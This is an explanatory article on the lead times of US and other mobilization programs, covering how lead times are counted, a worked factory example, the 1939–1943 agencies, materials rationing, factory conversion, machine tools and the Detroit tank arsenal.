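# Lead Times of Wartime Industrial and Scientific Mobilization

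## What a mobilization lead time is and how it is counted

Mobilization means redirecting a country's industry, skilled people and money to an urgent public purpose, usually a war, though governments have also mobilized for a Moon landing and for vaccines. *Joint Mobilization Planning* (2018), a handbook for the US armed forces from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defines it as "assembling and organizing national resources to support national objectives" in an emergency, and much of the handbook concerns the call-up of reserve troops. According to Hacker (2025) in *Arsenal of Democracy*, a study of US munitions production in the Second World War, perhaps the greatest lesson American planners took from the First World War was that industry takes much longer to equip an army than the military takes to raise and train one.

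A lead time is the time between a stated start event and a stated result. Most of the evidence on mobilization lead times comes from six programs. Between 1940 and 1943, US industry turned from civilian goods to munitions. From 1940 to 1945, new laboratories such as the Radiation Laboratory at MIT turned research on radar and other devices into equipment for the front. The Manhattan Project, which historians date from as early as 1939 or as late as 1942, produced the atomic bombs of August 1945. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the United States built up a space program that landed people on the Moon in 1969. Operation Warp Speed (2020–2021) was the US effort to develop and manufacture COVID-19 vaccines. Since 2022, the United States and European countries have been trying to multiply their output of artillery shells for Ukraine.

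Several of these were crash programs, which put speed ahead of cost and ordinary procedure. A government might one day want to mobilize AI researchers and compute (the chips, data centers and power that train and run AI models) in a similar way. Delays would matter most in an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research.

### Start events and results

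US Army planners of the 1920s and 1930s tried to give mobilization a single start date. Their plans ran from "M-Day", when the government would take wide powers over the economy. Hacker points out that they needed such a date to project a schedule forward. The planners dropped the idea in 1939, when industry was already expanding, and no M-Day ever came. Hacker lists several later dates that could each be taken as the actual start.

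A count can start from the warning (the event that reveals the danger), the decision (a leader commits the country to act), the money (a legislature votes funds or an agency signs contracts) or the organization (someone sets up the body that will run the effort). These need not come in that order. The count can end at the first article (the first production-line unit to pass the buyer's tests), first use (the first time anyone relies on the product in the field), the target rate (the monthly output a program set out to reach) or peak output (the highest monthly output it achieved). Peak output can mislead, because production also peaks when buyers have enough and cut their orders.

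The table below gives lead times for the American mobilization, counted from four starting points to three results. The dates come from Hacker and from Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*. Where they give only a season, the counts end in July 1942 and December 1943.

| Months counted from | One ammunition plant of every essential type running (end of 1941) | Main phase of plant construction over (summer 1942) | Munitions output at its peak (late 1943) |
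|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Agreement, September 1938 (warning) | 39 | 46 | 63 |
| War Resources Board, August 1939 (organization) | 28 | 35 | 52 |
| Munitions Program, June 1940 (money) | 18 | 25 | 42 |
| Attack on Pearl Harbor, December 1941 (entry into the war) | 0 | 7 | 24 |

President Roosevelt's call in May 1940 for 50,000 aircraft a year is the closest thing to a decision, and counting from it would add one month to the third row. A writer can therefore accurately report that the United States mobilized in seven months or in more than five years.

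The accuracy of a forecast also depends on which events are used to measure the lead time. Prewar plans assumed that mobilization would take eighteen months. Hacker treats this as a serious underestimate, and it was if the count ends at peak output. But it did take eighteen months to get from funding to the first working plant of each type. The right pair of events depends on the question. The count should start at the warning if the question is whether a country could respond in time to a surprise, because hesitation is part of the delay, and at funding if the question is how fast factories can grow.

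A lead time is more useful as an explanation when its start and end are both specified. *Industrial Mobilization* (Cancian, Saxton and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the time from first order to quantity production of artillery in the First World War at 12 to 18 months. The United States was in that war for 19 months, which helps explain why its troops fought largely with French and British weapons.

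### Lead times in defense procurement

Procurement officials have the most exact definitions of lead time, but even theirs conflict. The Department of Defense's *Financial Management Regulation* (2017), which sets the rules for the Pentagon's budget papers, defines administrative lead time as the time officials need for the paperwork leading to a contract, and production lead time as the time a contractor needs to produce an item once it has the contract. On the regulation's form for production schedules, "procurement leadtime" means the sum of the two, excluding time spent on paperwork before October 1, when the US fiscal year begins. On another form in the same chapter, the term covers only the time from contract award to delivery of the first unit. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), which manages arms sales to allies, counts from when officials begin the procurement until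 the supply system receives the production model, rather than a prototype.

In a hypothetical purchase, officials start the paperwork on July 1, sign the contract the following January 1 and receive the first unit a year later. The procurement lead time is 12 months on one Pentagon form, 15 on the other and 18 by the DSCA's definition.

The contractor controls only part of the production lead time. The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which buys parts and supplies for the US forces, divides it into four steps: administration after the award, manufacturing, testing and inspection, and acceptance of the delivery. If the agency has not bought a part for five years and the part's drawings are out of date, the wait for new drawings counts toward the lead time. First-article testing alone can take DLA suppliers three to 18 months.

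None of these definitions covers the ramp-up, the period between the first article and the target production rate, which is a large gap for a mobilization. Cancian and colleagues could not find data on how long US weapons plants would need to move from their normal rate to their maximum. They used the lead time for a repeat order instead, which ranged from two months to four years, and warned that the true figure was probably longer.

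### The chain of dependent steps

Most mobilizations pass through the same steps: a decision, legal authority, money, staff, a design, plant and tools, and the ramp-up. The tools include machine tools, which cut or shape metal parts and are needed to equip other factories. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list twelve "resource areas", including law, funding, manpower, facilities and transport, and stress that each depends on the others. Increasing weapons production, for instance, takes skilled workers from civilian firms and may require waivers of environmental and safety rules.

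Some steps have to wait for others. An agency cannot sign contracts before it has authority and money, and a production line cannot run until it has a design, a building, tools and trained workers. Much of the work on those four can overlap, since a firm can train workers while builders are still pouring concrete. Design is the difficult one because so much of the other work depends on it. Hacker writes that in 1940 industrial planners could not begin to expand aircraft production until the War Department had decided how many aircraft of each type and model it needed. The acting chief of Army ordnance complained that most of his requirements had changed at least seven times in fifteen months.

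The longest chain of dependent steps, which engineers call the critical path, sets the total lead time. Only time saved on this path shortens the program, and only until another chain becomes the longest.

Doing some of the work before the start event shortens the chain. Usable research, hardware, plant or staff that already exists at that point is a head start. The US Army gained a small head start in the late 1930s through educational orders, which were peacetime contracts that taught a firm to make a military item. Conversion, which means switching an existing civilian plant to military production, uses a head start that someone else paid for. Overlapping steps that would normally follow one another also shortens the chain. In at-risk production, a government or firm builds plant or stock before it knows that the product works, and loses the money if the product fails.

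### An invented factory

Suppose that a government decides to make a new field radio at a target rate of 1,600 a month. All the numbers here are invented. Getting legal authority and money takes 4 months, and then three lines of work start together:

- Builders put up the factory in 12 months.
- Engineers finish the design in 4 months and only then order machine tools, which take 10 months to arrive. That makes 14.
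- Managers recruit and train the workers in 6 months.

The longest of these takes 14 months. Installing the tools and producing a radio that passes its tests takes another 4, so the first article appears 4 + 14 + 4 = 22 months after the decision. The same jobs done one after another would have taken 40 months.

The line starts at 50 radios a month. If output doubles at a steady pace, the number of doublings needed is

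n = log₂(target rate ÷ initial rate) = log₂(1,600 ÷ 50) = log₂ 32 = 5.

With a doubling time of 3 months, the ramp-up takes 5 × 3 = 15 months, and the lead time from decision to target rate is 22 + 15 = 37 months.

Suppose the engineers order the machine tools two months before they finish the design, accepting that some tools may turn out wrong. Design and tools together now take 12 months instead of 14, and the total falls to 35. If they take the further risk of ordering the tools on the first day, the total stays at 35, because the building still takes 12 months and is now the longest chain. Faster training would not have shortened the total in any of these cases.

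Cutting the ramp-up's doubling time from 3 months to 2 saves 5 months, more than any of the overlaps. Doubling the target to 3,200 a month adds one doubling, or 3 months, but this is a best case because the formula assumes that the plant has room for the extra output. Real output tends to jump as new lines open and level off as the plant fills up, and doubling times differ a great deal between products.

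A buyer may also care more about the total delivered than the rate. The factory makes about 6,700 radios during its 15-month ramp-up, roughly as many as it will make in four months at the full rate.

### Redirecting what exists and building more

The radio example concerns a flow, a monthly output that somebody has to build up. A government can also redirect a stock, meaning goods or capacity that already exist. This requires authority and a handover but no new factory or ramp-up, so the lead time can be far shorter. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect to meet nearly all of their extra communications needs from unused and redirected capacity. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, can help both to build up output and to redirect what exists, because it lets the president fund industrial capacity and put government orders first. Priority for government orders moves the military to the front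 of the queue for goods that factories are already making, but does not by itself increase output.

A stock is limited by its size. In May 1940, by Hacker's figures, the US Army owned about 12,000 bombs of 500 pounds and 4,300 of 1,000 pounds. Between July 1940 and August 1945 it procured more than 33 million bombs of all sizes, an average of more than 17,000 a day, which exceeds the entire May 1940 stock of those two sizes.

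A surge raises a flow by getting more out of existing plants, mainly by adding shifts, while full mobilization adds new plants and converts civilian ones. The Department of Defense measures the room for a surge by comparing the "1-8-5" rate, with one shift working eight hours a day, five days a week, to the maximum rate with tooling that the contractor already has or has planned. A week has 168 hours and a single shift fills 40 of them, so even a plant that never stopped could multiply its output only about fourfold, which is two of the five doublings the radio factory needed.

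Actual surges are much smaller than fourfold. For the Apache attack helicopter, Cancian and colleagues give a one-shift rate of 98 a year and a maximum of 144, about 47% higher. They calculate that replacing the entire inventory of 639 would take 6.5 years at the one-shift rate. If the plant needs a year to reach its maximum and keeps producing at 98 a year meanwhile, replacement takes 1 + (639 − 98) ÷ 144, or about 4.8 years. Across major weapons programs, surging production cuts the average replacement time from 13.8 years to 8.4. Even the surge estimates may be optimistic, because some program offices seem to have tripled their one-shift rate without checking whether the plant could do it.

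In 1940 the United States chose mobilization over a surge. Hacker stresses that new factories competed with current weapons production for scarce resources, and that the Army drew heavy criticism for building powder and shell-loading plants before it had fully used the existing ones. The criticism stopped after Pearl Harbor. By then 57 percent of the War Department's new plant construction was complete, yet deliveries of most munitions did not peak until late 1943 or 1944, so the decision to build new plants in effect determined when the country could fight at full strength.

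Analysts disagree about whether a surge would be enough for a major war today. Cancian and colleagues think it would not. If an intense land war destroyed 1 percent of US tanks a day, the Army would lose about 390 a month. Surge production was 29 a month, so it would replace roughly one lost tank in thirteen, and the rest would have to wait for new plants. Wanek (2026), in *Arsenal in Transition*, likewise finds that US industry cannot raise production fast enough for high-intensity war. An article from NDU Press (2020), the publisher of the US National Defense University, argues instead that losses in a war with China would exceed current production of some items, but not by a wide margin, and that the country could manage without widespread conversion of civilian industry. Part of the disagreement is about which war to expect, since a conflict with China need not put every American armored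 brigade into battle at once. The article also concedes that any prediction about such a war is guesswork, because the United States has not fought an equal since Korea.

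## How long the US government took to gain control over industry, 1939–1943

To redirect industry, a government must first give someone the authority to tell firms what to make and what to stop making. The Roosevelt administration set up a board to study how to do this in August 1939. No single official had both the legal power and the president's steady backing to settle disputes among all the agencies involved until May 1943. That was 45 months after the board was set up and 17 months after Pearl Harbor.

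### Why the prewar plans failed

The War Department wrote Industrial Mobilization Plans in 1930, 1933, 1936 and 1939. The later versions put a single administrator in charge of the war economy, with control over prices, wages, labor and foreign trade. The planners tied the starting day, M-Day, to a declaration of war. According to Gropman, they found it inconceivable that the United States would begin mobilizing earlier. Some of them noticed the gap and drafted a law to let the plan start at a national emergency, but, as Wanek recounts, Congress never passed it. The plan was therefore of little help while the country was rearming in peacetime.

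The 1939 version of the mobilization plan was only 18 pages long. The military planners who wrote it knew little about industry and expected civilian plants to adapt easily. They had not allowed for arming allies or for an office to collect statistics, and the available figures were poor. The Army and Navy Munitions Board, which coordinated the two services' buying plans, estimated that an army of 4 million would need 25,000 tons of copper in the first two years of a war, but the real requirement was nearly 1 million tons.

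Roosevelt also had political reasons to reject the plan. Labor leaders, farm groups and many of his New Deal supporters opposed it, and critics called it a scheme to drive the country into war and put the military in charge of the economy. The planners' factory surveys proved more useful than their plan. More than 90 percent of the ordnance contracts that the services negotiated went to firms that officers had surveyed between the wars.

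The planners' estimate of 18 months was nearly right if counted from the declaration of war, as they intended. The 18 months then ended in June 1943, and *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) reports that monthly munitions output in July 1943 was 86 percent of its wartime maximum. But the estimate was close only because the country had already been mobilizing for 18 months when it declared war.

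### Six agencies in four years

The table, which draws on Gropman and Wanek, lists the agencies that Roosevelt tried in place of the plan.

| Agency | Created | Months since August 1939 | Could command | Could not command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War Resources Board | August 1939 | 0 | Nothing: it reviewed the 1939 plan | Any firm or agency |
| National Defense Advisory Commission | May 1940 | 9 | From October 1940, priority for military orders, though it never used compulsion on private firms | Army and Navy buying |
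| Office of Production Management (OPM) | January 1941 | 17 | Priority for military orders | Military contracts and, at first, civilian production |
| Supply Priorities and Allocations Board | August 1941 | 24 | The division of materials among military, allied and civilian users | Officials who appealed over its head to Roosevelt |
| War Production Board (WPB) | January 1942 | 29 | All production and materials, including compulsory war orders and the seizure of property | Manpower and, by its chairman's choice, military buying |
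| Office of War Mobilization | May 1943 | 45 | Disputes among all the supply agencies, including the military ones | Strategy and foreign affairs |

The War Resources Board, a group drawn mainly from big business, endorsed most of the plan. Roosevelt dissolved it after three months and kept its report secret. He didn't replace it until Germany attacked France in May 1940, when he revived the Advisory Commission from the First World War. He chose it because the law behind it was still in force, so he didn't need a vote in Congress. The commission had no chairman, and its seven advisers each reported to him separately.

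The Office of Production Management (OPM) had two heads, William Knudsen of General Motors and the union leader Sidney Hillman. It could put an Army order for aluminum ahead of a civilian one, but it had no clear power to decide whether the remaining aluminum should go into juke boxes or cooking pots. Congress granted that power on May 31, 1941, but Roosevelt did not delegate it to an agency until August 28, 89 days later. *Rounding Out Defense Organization*, a chapter of the official history that the Bureau of the Budget published in 1946, gives two reasons for the delay. OPM, staffed largely by businessmen, was fighting the Office of Price Administration and Civilian Supply, staffed largely by civil servants and academics, for control of civilian supply. The administration also held back other domestic questions until Congress had voted on keeping drafted men in the Army beyond their first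 year. The House approved the extension on August 12 by 203 votes to 202.

The Supply Priorities and Allocations Board was a compromise between the two camps. Its executive director, Donald Nelson, formerly of Sears, was arguably Knudsen's superior on the board but his subordinate in another office. Even so, in October 1941 the board halted nonessential construction and told manufacturers to stop using copper in almost all civilian products.

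Forty days after Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt gave all his powers over production to one man, Donald Nelson, the chairman of the War Production Board (WPB). Nelson chose to let the Army and Navy keep placing their own contracts. According to *Defensive War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's history of the war, he thought that he could not recruit the right people for a separate buying organization and that a takeover would slow production. A Senate committee under Harry Truman later concluded that many of Nelson's difficulties might never have arisen if he had taken over the buying.

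The last step required hardly any new staff. James Byrnes, a former Supreme Court justice, ran the Office of War Mobilization from the White House with ten people at first, while the WPB grew to 20,000. He let the other agencies do the work and settled their disputes. When the Navy tried to go around him, Roosevelt passed its memoranda to Byrnes to answer. Roosevelt had never given Nelson that kind of support, and for much of 1942 and 1943 this limited the government's control over industry more than any lack of legal power did.

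### Stopping car production

Americans bought about 3.7 million cars in 1940, and the auto industry used 80 percent of the country's rubber and 34 percent of its lead. Only 8 percent of autoworkers did defense work that year. Carmakers were enjoying their best sales since the Depression and had little reason to switch to defense work.

On April 17, 1941, Knudsen proposed that automakers cut passenger car production by 20 percent for six months, starting August 1. They largely agreed, partly because the cut was temporary and was measured against a year of record production, so it would barely reduce sales. The final terms cut production by 21.5 percent at the three largest firms and 15 percent at medium-sized ones, and exempted small ones. The Office of Production Management (OPM) feared that a deeper cut would put people out of work before defense contracts could employ them, and it did not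 know how much the military would need.

In July 1941 Leon Henderson, who headed the rival price and civilian supply office, announced a compulsory 50 percent cut in passenger car production without consulting the Office of Production Management (OPM). After a dispute that reached Roosevelt, Knudsen announced a compulsory cut of 43 percent for the year from August 1941 to July 1942. Wanek notes that one history puts this second cut at 50 percent as well. At its first meeting in January 1942, the War Production Board (WPB) ordered firms to stop making passenger cars once they had filled that month's quotas. The last car came off the line on February 10, and by July an estimated 95.1 percent of the industry was on defense work.

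| Start event | Result | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal of a 20 percent cut, April 17, 1941 | Start of the compulsory cut, August 1941 | 3.5 months |
| Proposal of a 20 percent cut, April 17, 1941 | Last passenger car, February 10, 1942 | 10 months |
| Attack on Pearl Harbor, December 7, 1941 | Last passenger car, February 10, 1942 | 2 months |
| Last passenger car, February 10, 1942 | 95 percent of the industry on defense work, July 1942 | 5 months |
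| Proposal of a 20 percent cut, April 17, 1941 | 95 percent of the industry on defense work, July 1942 | 15 months |

More than half of the 15 months had passed before Pearl Harbor. Once the country was at war, the government took only two months to shut down its largest consumer industry. The next five months are a less reliable guide to how fast a factory can change products, because some of the new defense plants had been under construction since 1940. The 95 percent figure is munitions' share of the industry's work, which rises when car production stops even if munitions output stays the same, so it does not show that the carmakers had reached their target rates by July.

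### From priority ratings to rationed metal

Stopping civilian production freed materials, but officials still had to divide them among military programs. Their first method, introduced in the summer of 1940, was the priority rating. Officials graded contracts A, B or C, with ten steps within each letter, and a supplier had to fill higher-rated orders first. A contractor could pass his rating on to his own suppliers for whatever he thought he needed.

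A rating determined an order's place in the queue but did not limit total orders. Suppose that mills can ship 100 tons of copper in a month and holders of the top rating order 150. Their orders all go ahead of lower-rated ones, but the rating does not determine which 50 tons will go undelivered. People in the system came to call a high rating a "hunting license". Officials who did not want to be blamed for a late project gave it the top rating, and contractors did the same for their subcontracts. In November 1941 the government split the top grade, A-1, into ten new ones, and later added AA and AAA above them, but each new grade filled up in turn.

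The money that followed Pearl Harbor overwhelmed this system. Congress appropriated almost $100 billion within six months. In the first half of 1942 the services placed more than $100 billion of contracts, more than the US economy had ever produced in a year. Firms filed as many as 130,000 applications for priority help in one week that June. *Defensive War* describes locomotive plants that switched to making tanks when the country needed locomotives more. *Full Tide of War*, the later part of the same history, reports that scores and perhaps hundreds of production lines stopped briefly that summer and fall because materials had not arrived.

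The WPB's first replacement was the Production Requirements Plan. A few manufacturers had used it voluntarily since late 1941, and in June 1942 the board made it compulsory for about 30,000 metalworking plants, starting in the third quarter. Each plant reported its orders, its stocks and the metal it would need. The WPB added up the requests, compared them with the expected supply, and told each plant how much it could buy over the next three months. In principle this solved the copper problem above and kept plants from receiving steel that they could not use for lack of copper. But component makers often did not know which weapons their parts would go into, the WPB had too few staff to process the reports, and the Army opposed a scheme that would displace its own priority system.

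In November 1942 the WPB announced the Controlled Materials Plan. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) defined the controlled materials as carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminum, with room to add others. Instead of dealing with every plant, the board now divided each metal among a few large "claimant agencies", such as the War Department and the Maritime Commission:

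1. Contractors reported how much metal each product required, and the claimant agencies added up their needs.
2. The WPB compared the total with supply and gave each agency an allotment.
3. The agency cut its program to fit and divided the allotment among its main contractors.
4. The contractors passed shares to their subcontractors, each with a number that worked as a ration ticket at the mill.

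For the last quarter of 1943, the agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel. The War Production Board (WPB) expected a supply of 15.4 million tons but allotted 16.7 million, about 85 percent of the request. A firm that cheated risked a $10,000 fine, and its managers risked a year in prison.

The plan went into partial operation on April 1, 1943, and full operation on July 1, eight months after it was announced and about three years after the first priority ratings (U.S. Naval Institute 1943). A likely reason for the slow start, according to Landon-Lane and Rockoff, was the difficulty of finding experienced people willing to move to Washington. The search for them takes up almost all of the files on the plan kept by Ferdinand Eberstadt, the banker who designed it. Nelson fired Eberstadt in February 1943, before the plan began.

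### Did the Controlled Materials Plan make the difference?

Eliot Janeway gave the plan the highest praise in *The Struggle for Survival* (1951). Output of finished munitions rose from a little over $30 billion in 1942 to almost $60 billion in 1943, and Janeway credited the plan, which he said had "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower". Many later historians agreed, including Rockoff in an earlier book, which he and Landon-Lane count among the mistaken majority.

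Their main objection is that monthly output had already reached 86 percent of its maximum when the plan became compulsory. Annual totals obscure this because they make 1943 look like the year of the plan. Landon-Lane and Rockoff also tested the monthly series for changes in trend. They found that total munitions output began to grow faster in January 1942 and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944, with no acceleration in between. Ammunition was the only category that sped up between those dates, in February 1943, before the plan had even partly started.

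They also argue that the metals were no longer very scarce. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminum production in October, because orders fell. In the third quarter of 1943 the claimant agencies passed on only 93 percent of the carbon steel that the WPB had allotted them, which suggests that the ration tickets were not worth much. This evidence is weaker for steel, because the board had allotted 11 percent more carbon steel than it expected the mills to make, so contractors still held tickets for slightly more than the whole supply. For copper, they held tickets for only 95 percent of the supply.

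Landon-Lane and Rockoff doubt that the plan's announcement in November 1942 could have improved matters before it took effect, since few manufacturers trusted the WPB by then and a firm that expected rationing had a reason to hoard. They do allow for some gain in efficiency from the plan. Labor productivity in the Maritime Commission's shipyards rose about 12 percent between July 1943 and its first peak. They treat this as an upper limit on the plan's contribution there, since long production runs explain much of the rise.

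Their own explanation is that munitions took time to build and that generous contracts set off something like the California gold rush. The timing evidence refutes Janeway's claim that the plan caused the great rise in output, but it does not show that profits could have produced that rise without government control. According to *Defensive War*, industry became eager for war work especially as the WPB's orders began to interfere with civilian production. The ban on new cars came at the start of the 1942 surge, whereas people joined the gold rush without a law to stop them from farming. Simple prohibitions, which the government could impose in weeks, may have mattered more than the elaborate allocation system that took until 1943.

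### Was the delay the price of consent?

Gropman thinks the United States mobilized slowly and badly, and that it could have produced more munitions sooner and might have ended the war earlier. The country had unused capacity, since about 5 million Americans were still unemployed at the end of 1941. Planners had studied the failures of the First World War for two decades, but Roosevelt rejected their plan, went through four agencies before Pearl Harbor, and returned to something like the plan in 1943.

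Others attribute the delay to the need for political support. *Rounding Out Defense Organization* suggests that a government cannot build a full war organization in peacetime, when the nation is unsure of its purpose, without severely straining the coalition behind it. Robert Cuff, in a commentary that Gropman cites, adds that business leaders had kept their independence through earlier crises and expected something in return for cooperating. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roosevelt Builds the Arsenal* (2013) takes a middle position. It argues that a less skillful politician could not have succeeded, but that Roosevelt made things worse by creating overlapping agencies and failing to support the people he put in charge.

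The argument from consent is strongest for the period before Pearl Harbor. Roosevelt had won an extension of the draft by only one vote, so he had good reason not to ask for control of the whole economy. Voluntary cooperation also had military value, since about 15 percent of industrial production was already going to war purposes when the United States entered the war. But the need for consent does not justify all of the prewar delay. Congress had granted the power to allocate materials in May 1941, and the administration spent the next three months deciding who should use it. Knudsen's 20 percent cut also shows how little voluntary agreement could achieve when it went against the firms' own interests.

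The need for political consent explains much less of the delay after December 1941, when Congress was voting money faster than the services could sensibly spend it. Authority stayed divided for another 17 months, mostly because Nelson left buying with the military and Roosevelt was reluctant to back him. This division led to idle production lines and to factories that the country could not supply with workers or materials. It is harder to say how much it reduced total output, because munitions production was already approaching its peak when Byrnes took over.

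## Converting old factories and building new ones, 1940–1942

In the late 1930s the United States made almost a third of the world's manufactured goods, but very few of its factories made weapons. By Hacker's figures, the whole US munitions industry could produce 12 tons of TNT a day in July 1940, whereas a single plant in West Virginia averaged 125 tons a day at its wartime peak. The government could add capacity by converting civilian factories or building new ones. Most of the car companies' early defense work went to new plants, even though conversion looks faster because a civilian factory already has a building, managers and workers.

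### What converted factories could make

Trucks and jeeps were the easiest products for car factories because they resembled cars. Converting a truck plant might require no more than a change of paint, according to *Resource Management* (Reed, Dickson and Hodge, 1984), a study of past mobilizations written for the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Most conversions were harder. The president of General Motors said that to convert one of the company's factories "you move everything out and start with blank space". Engineers could rebuild some of the old machines, but the new line consisted mainly of special machines for that one product. Conversion therefore saved time on putting up a building and assembling a workforce, but often not on getting tools.

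Car factories could also make parts for larger weapons. Knudsen brought aircraft parts to a meeting of carmakers, who measured them and decided their own plants could probably make them. After the United States entered the war, car companies built 75 percent of its aircraft engines. Firms whose skills were less obviously relevant also took part. When armor plate ran short, the Army hired a maker of car springs, which organized brick companies, stove makers and hardware firms to cut, harden and machine the plate. Bokel and Clark note in *Acquisition in World War II* that this was expensive but produced the plate on time.

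Car plants were poorly suited to final assembly of tanks and aircraft. They lacked the floor space for aircraft, and tanks required large reinforced buildings, a different layout and far more machine tools. Explosives and shells had no close civilian equivalent, and the Army wanted more of them than all the existing plants could make at full capacity. Its Ordnance Department, which bought weapons and ammunition, therefore expected from the start to need new plants.

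### How much of the car industry could convert?

Early estimates of how much car plant capacity firms could adapt to war work ranged from 15 to 50 percent, and the industry's own estimates were near the bottom of that range. Wanek reports that in October 1941 the car companies expected to do 62 percent of their defense work in new government-funded plants and 38 percent in converted ones.

Robert Patterson, the undersecretary of war, later told Truman's Senate committee that the carmakers had supplied inaccurate figures early on, and suggested that more of the industry could have converted with accurate ones. The committee observed that the firms changed their minds about their factories only after the government had stopped them from making cars. Wanek finds no direct evidence that the carmakers deliberately misled the government.

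The carmakers certainly had a motive to give low estimates, because they could keep selling cars if the government paid for separate weapons plants. Bos and Talbot (2001), in *Enough and On Time*, a history of the Detroit tank arsenal, write that Chrysler had idle capacity in 1940 but preferred to save the space for future cars. The estimates may still have been honest. How much of a factory can be converted depends on whether it must also keep making its old product, and until January 1942 the carmakers could assume they would keep making cars. The 62 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to what was technically possible, since it reflects what the firms wanted as well as what their buildings could hold.

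Aircraft companies also opposed conversion because they feared that Detroit would take over the commercial aircraft market after the war. They cooperated only after the carmakers promised to stay out of it. Even a successful conversion could leave a plant without customers. In the fall of 1940 the Army's Air Corps found that a shortage of shock-absorber struts was holding up aircraft production, and the government paid several tool companies to convert to making them. A year later struts were still scarce, but many of the new plants stood idle because aircraft builders preferred to wait longer for struts from an established supplier.

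### The wait for machine tools

Firms needed machine tools whether they converted a plant or built one. Ford had to design 8,128 new ones just to make aircraft engines. In 1940, most of the country's machine tools came from about 200 firms that averaged fewer than 100 employees each. Many of these firms were reluctant to expand because they feared that unused capacity would bankrupt them once the orders stopped. Their fear was reasonable. According to Reed and colleagues, the government sold so many surplus tools after the war that the industry did not begin to recover until 1949.

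As orders for tools surged, delivery times grew to between six and 12 months. Buyers added to the delay by ordering late, typically after finalizing the main contract for the weapon and often only when they needed the tools to start production. Toolmakers would not build up stock in advance because customers might cancel. Some firms also hoarded idle tools that other defense plants needed.

The government responded by ordering tools before any contractor asked for them. The Defense Plant Corporation, a federal body created in August 1940 to finance defense factories, bought tools for a common pool and assigned them to contractors as needs arose. Toolmakers could start work at once, and a contractor who won an order six months later might find the tools already finished. This resembles at-risk production, except that the uncertainty was about who would need the tools, not whether they would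 work.

Reed and colleagues describe a similar program during the Korean War. If nobody had ordered a tool by the time it was finished, the government took it for 82.5 percent of the list price, roughly what it had cost to make. If the maker later found a buyer, it kept the sale price and repaid the government what it had paid. Toolmakers could build ahead of demand with little risk of a loss.

The Defense Plant Corporation was late in building the tool pool for the Second World War. It made its first large purchase, worth $235 million, in May 1941, nine months after its creation, and its orders did not peak until 1942, at $1.36 billion. Wanek judges that government money effectively solved the tool shortage in tank production, but Chrysler's president, K. T. Keller, recalled that the company never had all the tools its tank schedules called for. In late 1943, Chrysler's aircraft-engine plant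 in Chicago still lacked a quarter of the 7,000 tools it needed.

### Moving the risk to the government

Larger firms shared the toolmakers' fear. A tank or powder plant would be of little use in peacetime, and nobody knew in 1940 how long the orders would last. The Defense Plant Corporation took over this risk by paying for the buildings and tools, keeping ownership of them, and leasing the plant to a firm that ran it for a fixed fee. Of the $1.53 billion that the corporation put into plants for the War Department, half was for carmakers.

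The Army and Navy also paid for some plants directly. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the government paid almost 90 percent of the cost of expanding and converting the aircraft industry. The new capacity was nearly complete within a year of the United States entering the war.

The government also often took on the risk of rising costs. Designs changed so much that firms could not predict what a weapon would cost to make, so under many contracts the government reimbursed their approved expenses and paid a fixed fee. Critics thought this encouraged waste, but it let firms begin work before the design or price was settled.

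Reed and colleagues estimate that construction cost $38 billion between 1940 and 1942, compared with $43 billion for all the military goods produced in those years. Officials started plants for aviation fuel, TNT and synthetic rubber at the same time without noticing that the compressor industry could not equip all three. They also built more than the country needed. By 1943 the 16 tank plants could make 7,705 tanks a month, but output peaked at about 4,000, and four of the plants closed before the end of the year. Some of this waste was hard to avoid because officials had to choose the size of the plants long before the Army knew how many tanks it wanted.

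### Powder and shell plants

In the summer of 1940 the Ordnance Department hired DuPont to build a smokeless powder plant for $26 million. By the end of the year, construction had begun on 22 munitions plants. The department eventually spent around $3 billion on more than 60 plants that the government owned and private firms ran. Bokel and Clark list 25 plants for loading ammunition, 21 for explosives and powder, and 12 for the chemicals that go into explosives. Most of the firms had never made munitions. Quaker Oats and Procter & Gamble, for example, ran loading plants because the Army cared more about good management than experience with explosives.

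Shell-loading plants took an average of nine months to build, whereas no British ordnance plant had been built in less than a year. But a loading plant only fills shells, so it is useless until other factories can supply the explosive. The first powder and TNT plants, which Hacker counts among those running by the end of 1941, took at most 18 months.

### The Detroit tank arsenal

The United States had almost no head start in tanks. In 1940 the Army had 28 tanks ready for combat and no plan for mass-producing more. It turned first to locomotive makers, who knew how to build heavy machines but made only a few at a time. Knudsen wanted a mass producer and asked Keller of Chrysler, who agreed although he had never seen a tank. Chrysler's engineers went to an Army arsenal in Illinois to look at one, took home the blueprints of the newest model, the M2A1, and built a full-size wooden copy in four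 and a half weeks.

On August 15, 1940, the Army agreed to build and equip a $21 million plant outside Detroit, and Chrysler agreed to run it and supply tanks at $33,500 each. The dates in the table come from Bos and Talbot.

| Event | Date | Months after the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | August 15, 1940 | 0 |
| Ground preparation begins | September 11, 1940 | 1 |
| Steel framing begins | November 1940 | 3 |
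| Workers start moving in machinery | Late January 1941 | 5 |
| Pilot M3 tank runs | April 11, 1941 | 8 |
| First M3 tanks leave the plant | April 24, 1941 | 8 |
| 500th tank | Early December 1941 | 16 |
| 2,000th tank | April 1942 | 20 |
| M4 replaces M3 | July 1942 | 23 |
| Record month, with 907 tanks | December 1942 | 28 |

The work went quickly because much of it overlapped. The M2A1 was obsolete before production could begin, so engineers from Chrysler and the Ordnance Department developed the larger M3 while builders put up the factory. Workers moved in heavy machinery before the last wall was in place, and a steam locomotive heated the building until the power plant was ready. The U.S. Army gives the lead time from contract to first tank as a little more than eight months. The lead time was more than 11 months if counted from the German attack on France in May 1940, which persuaded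 the Army that it needed tanks in large numbers.

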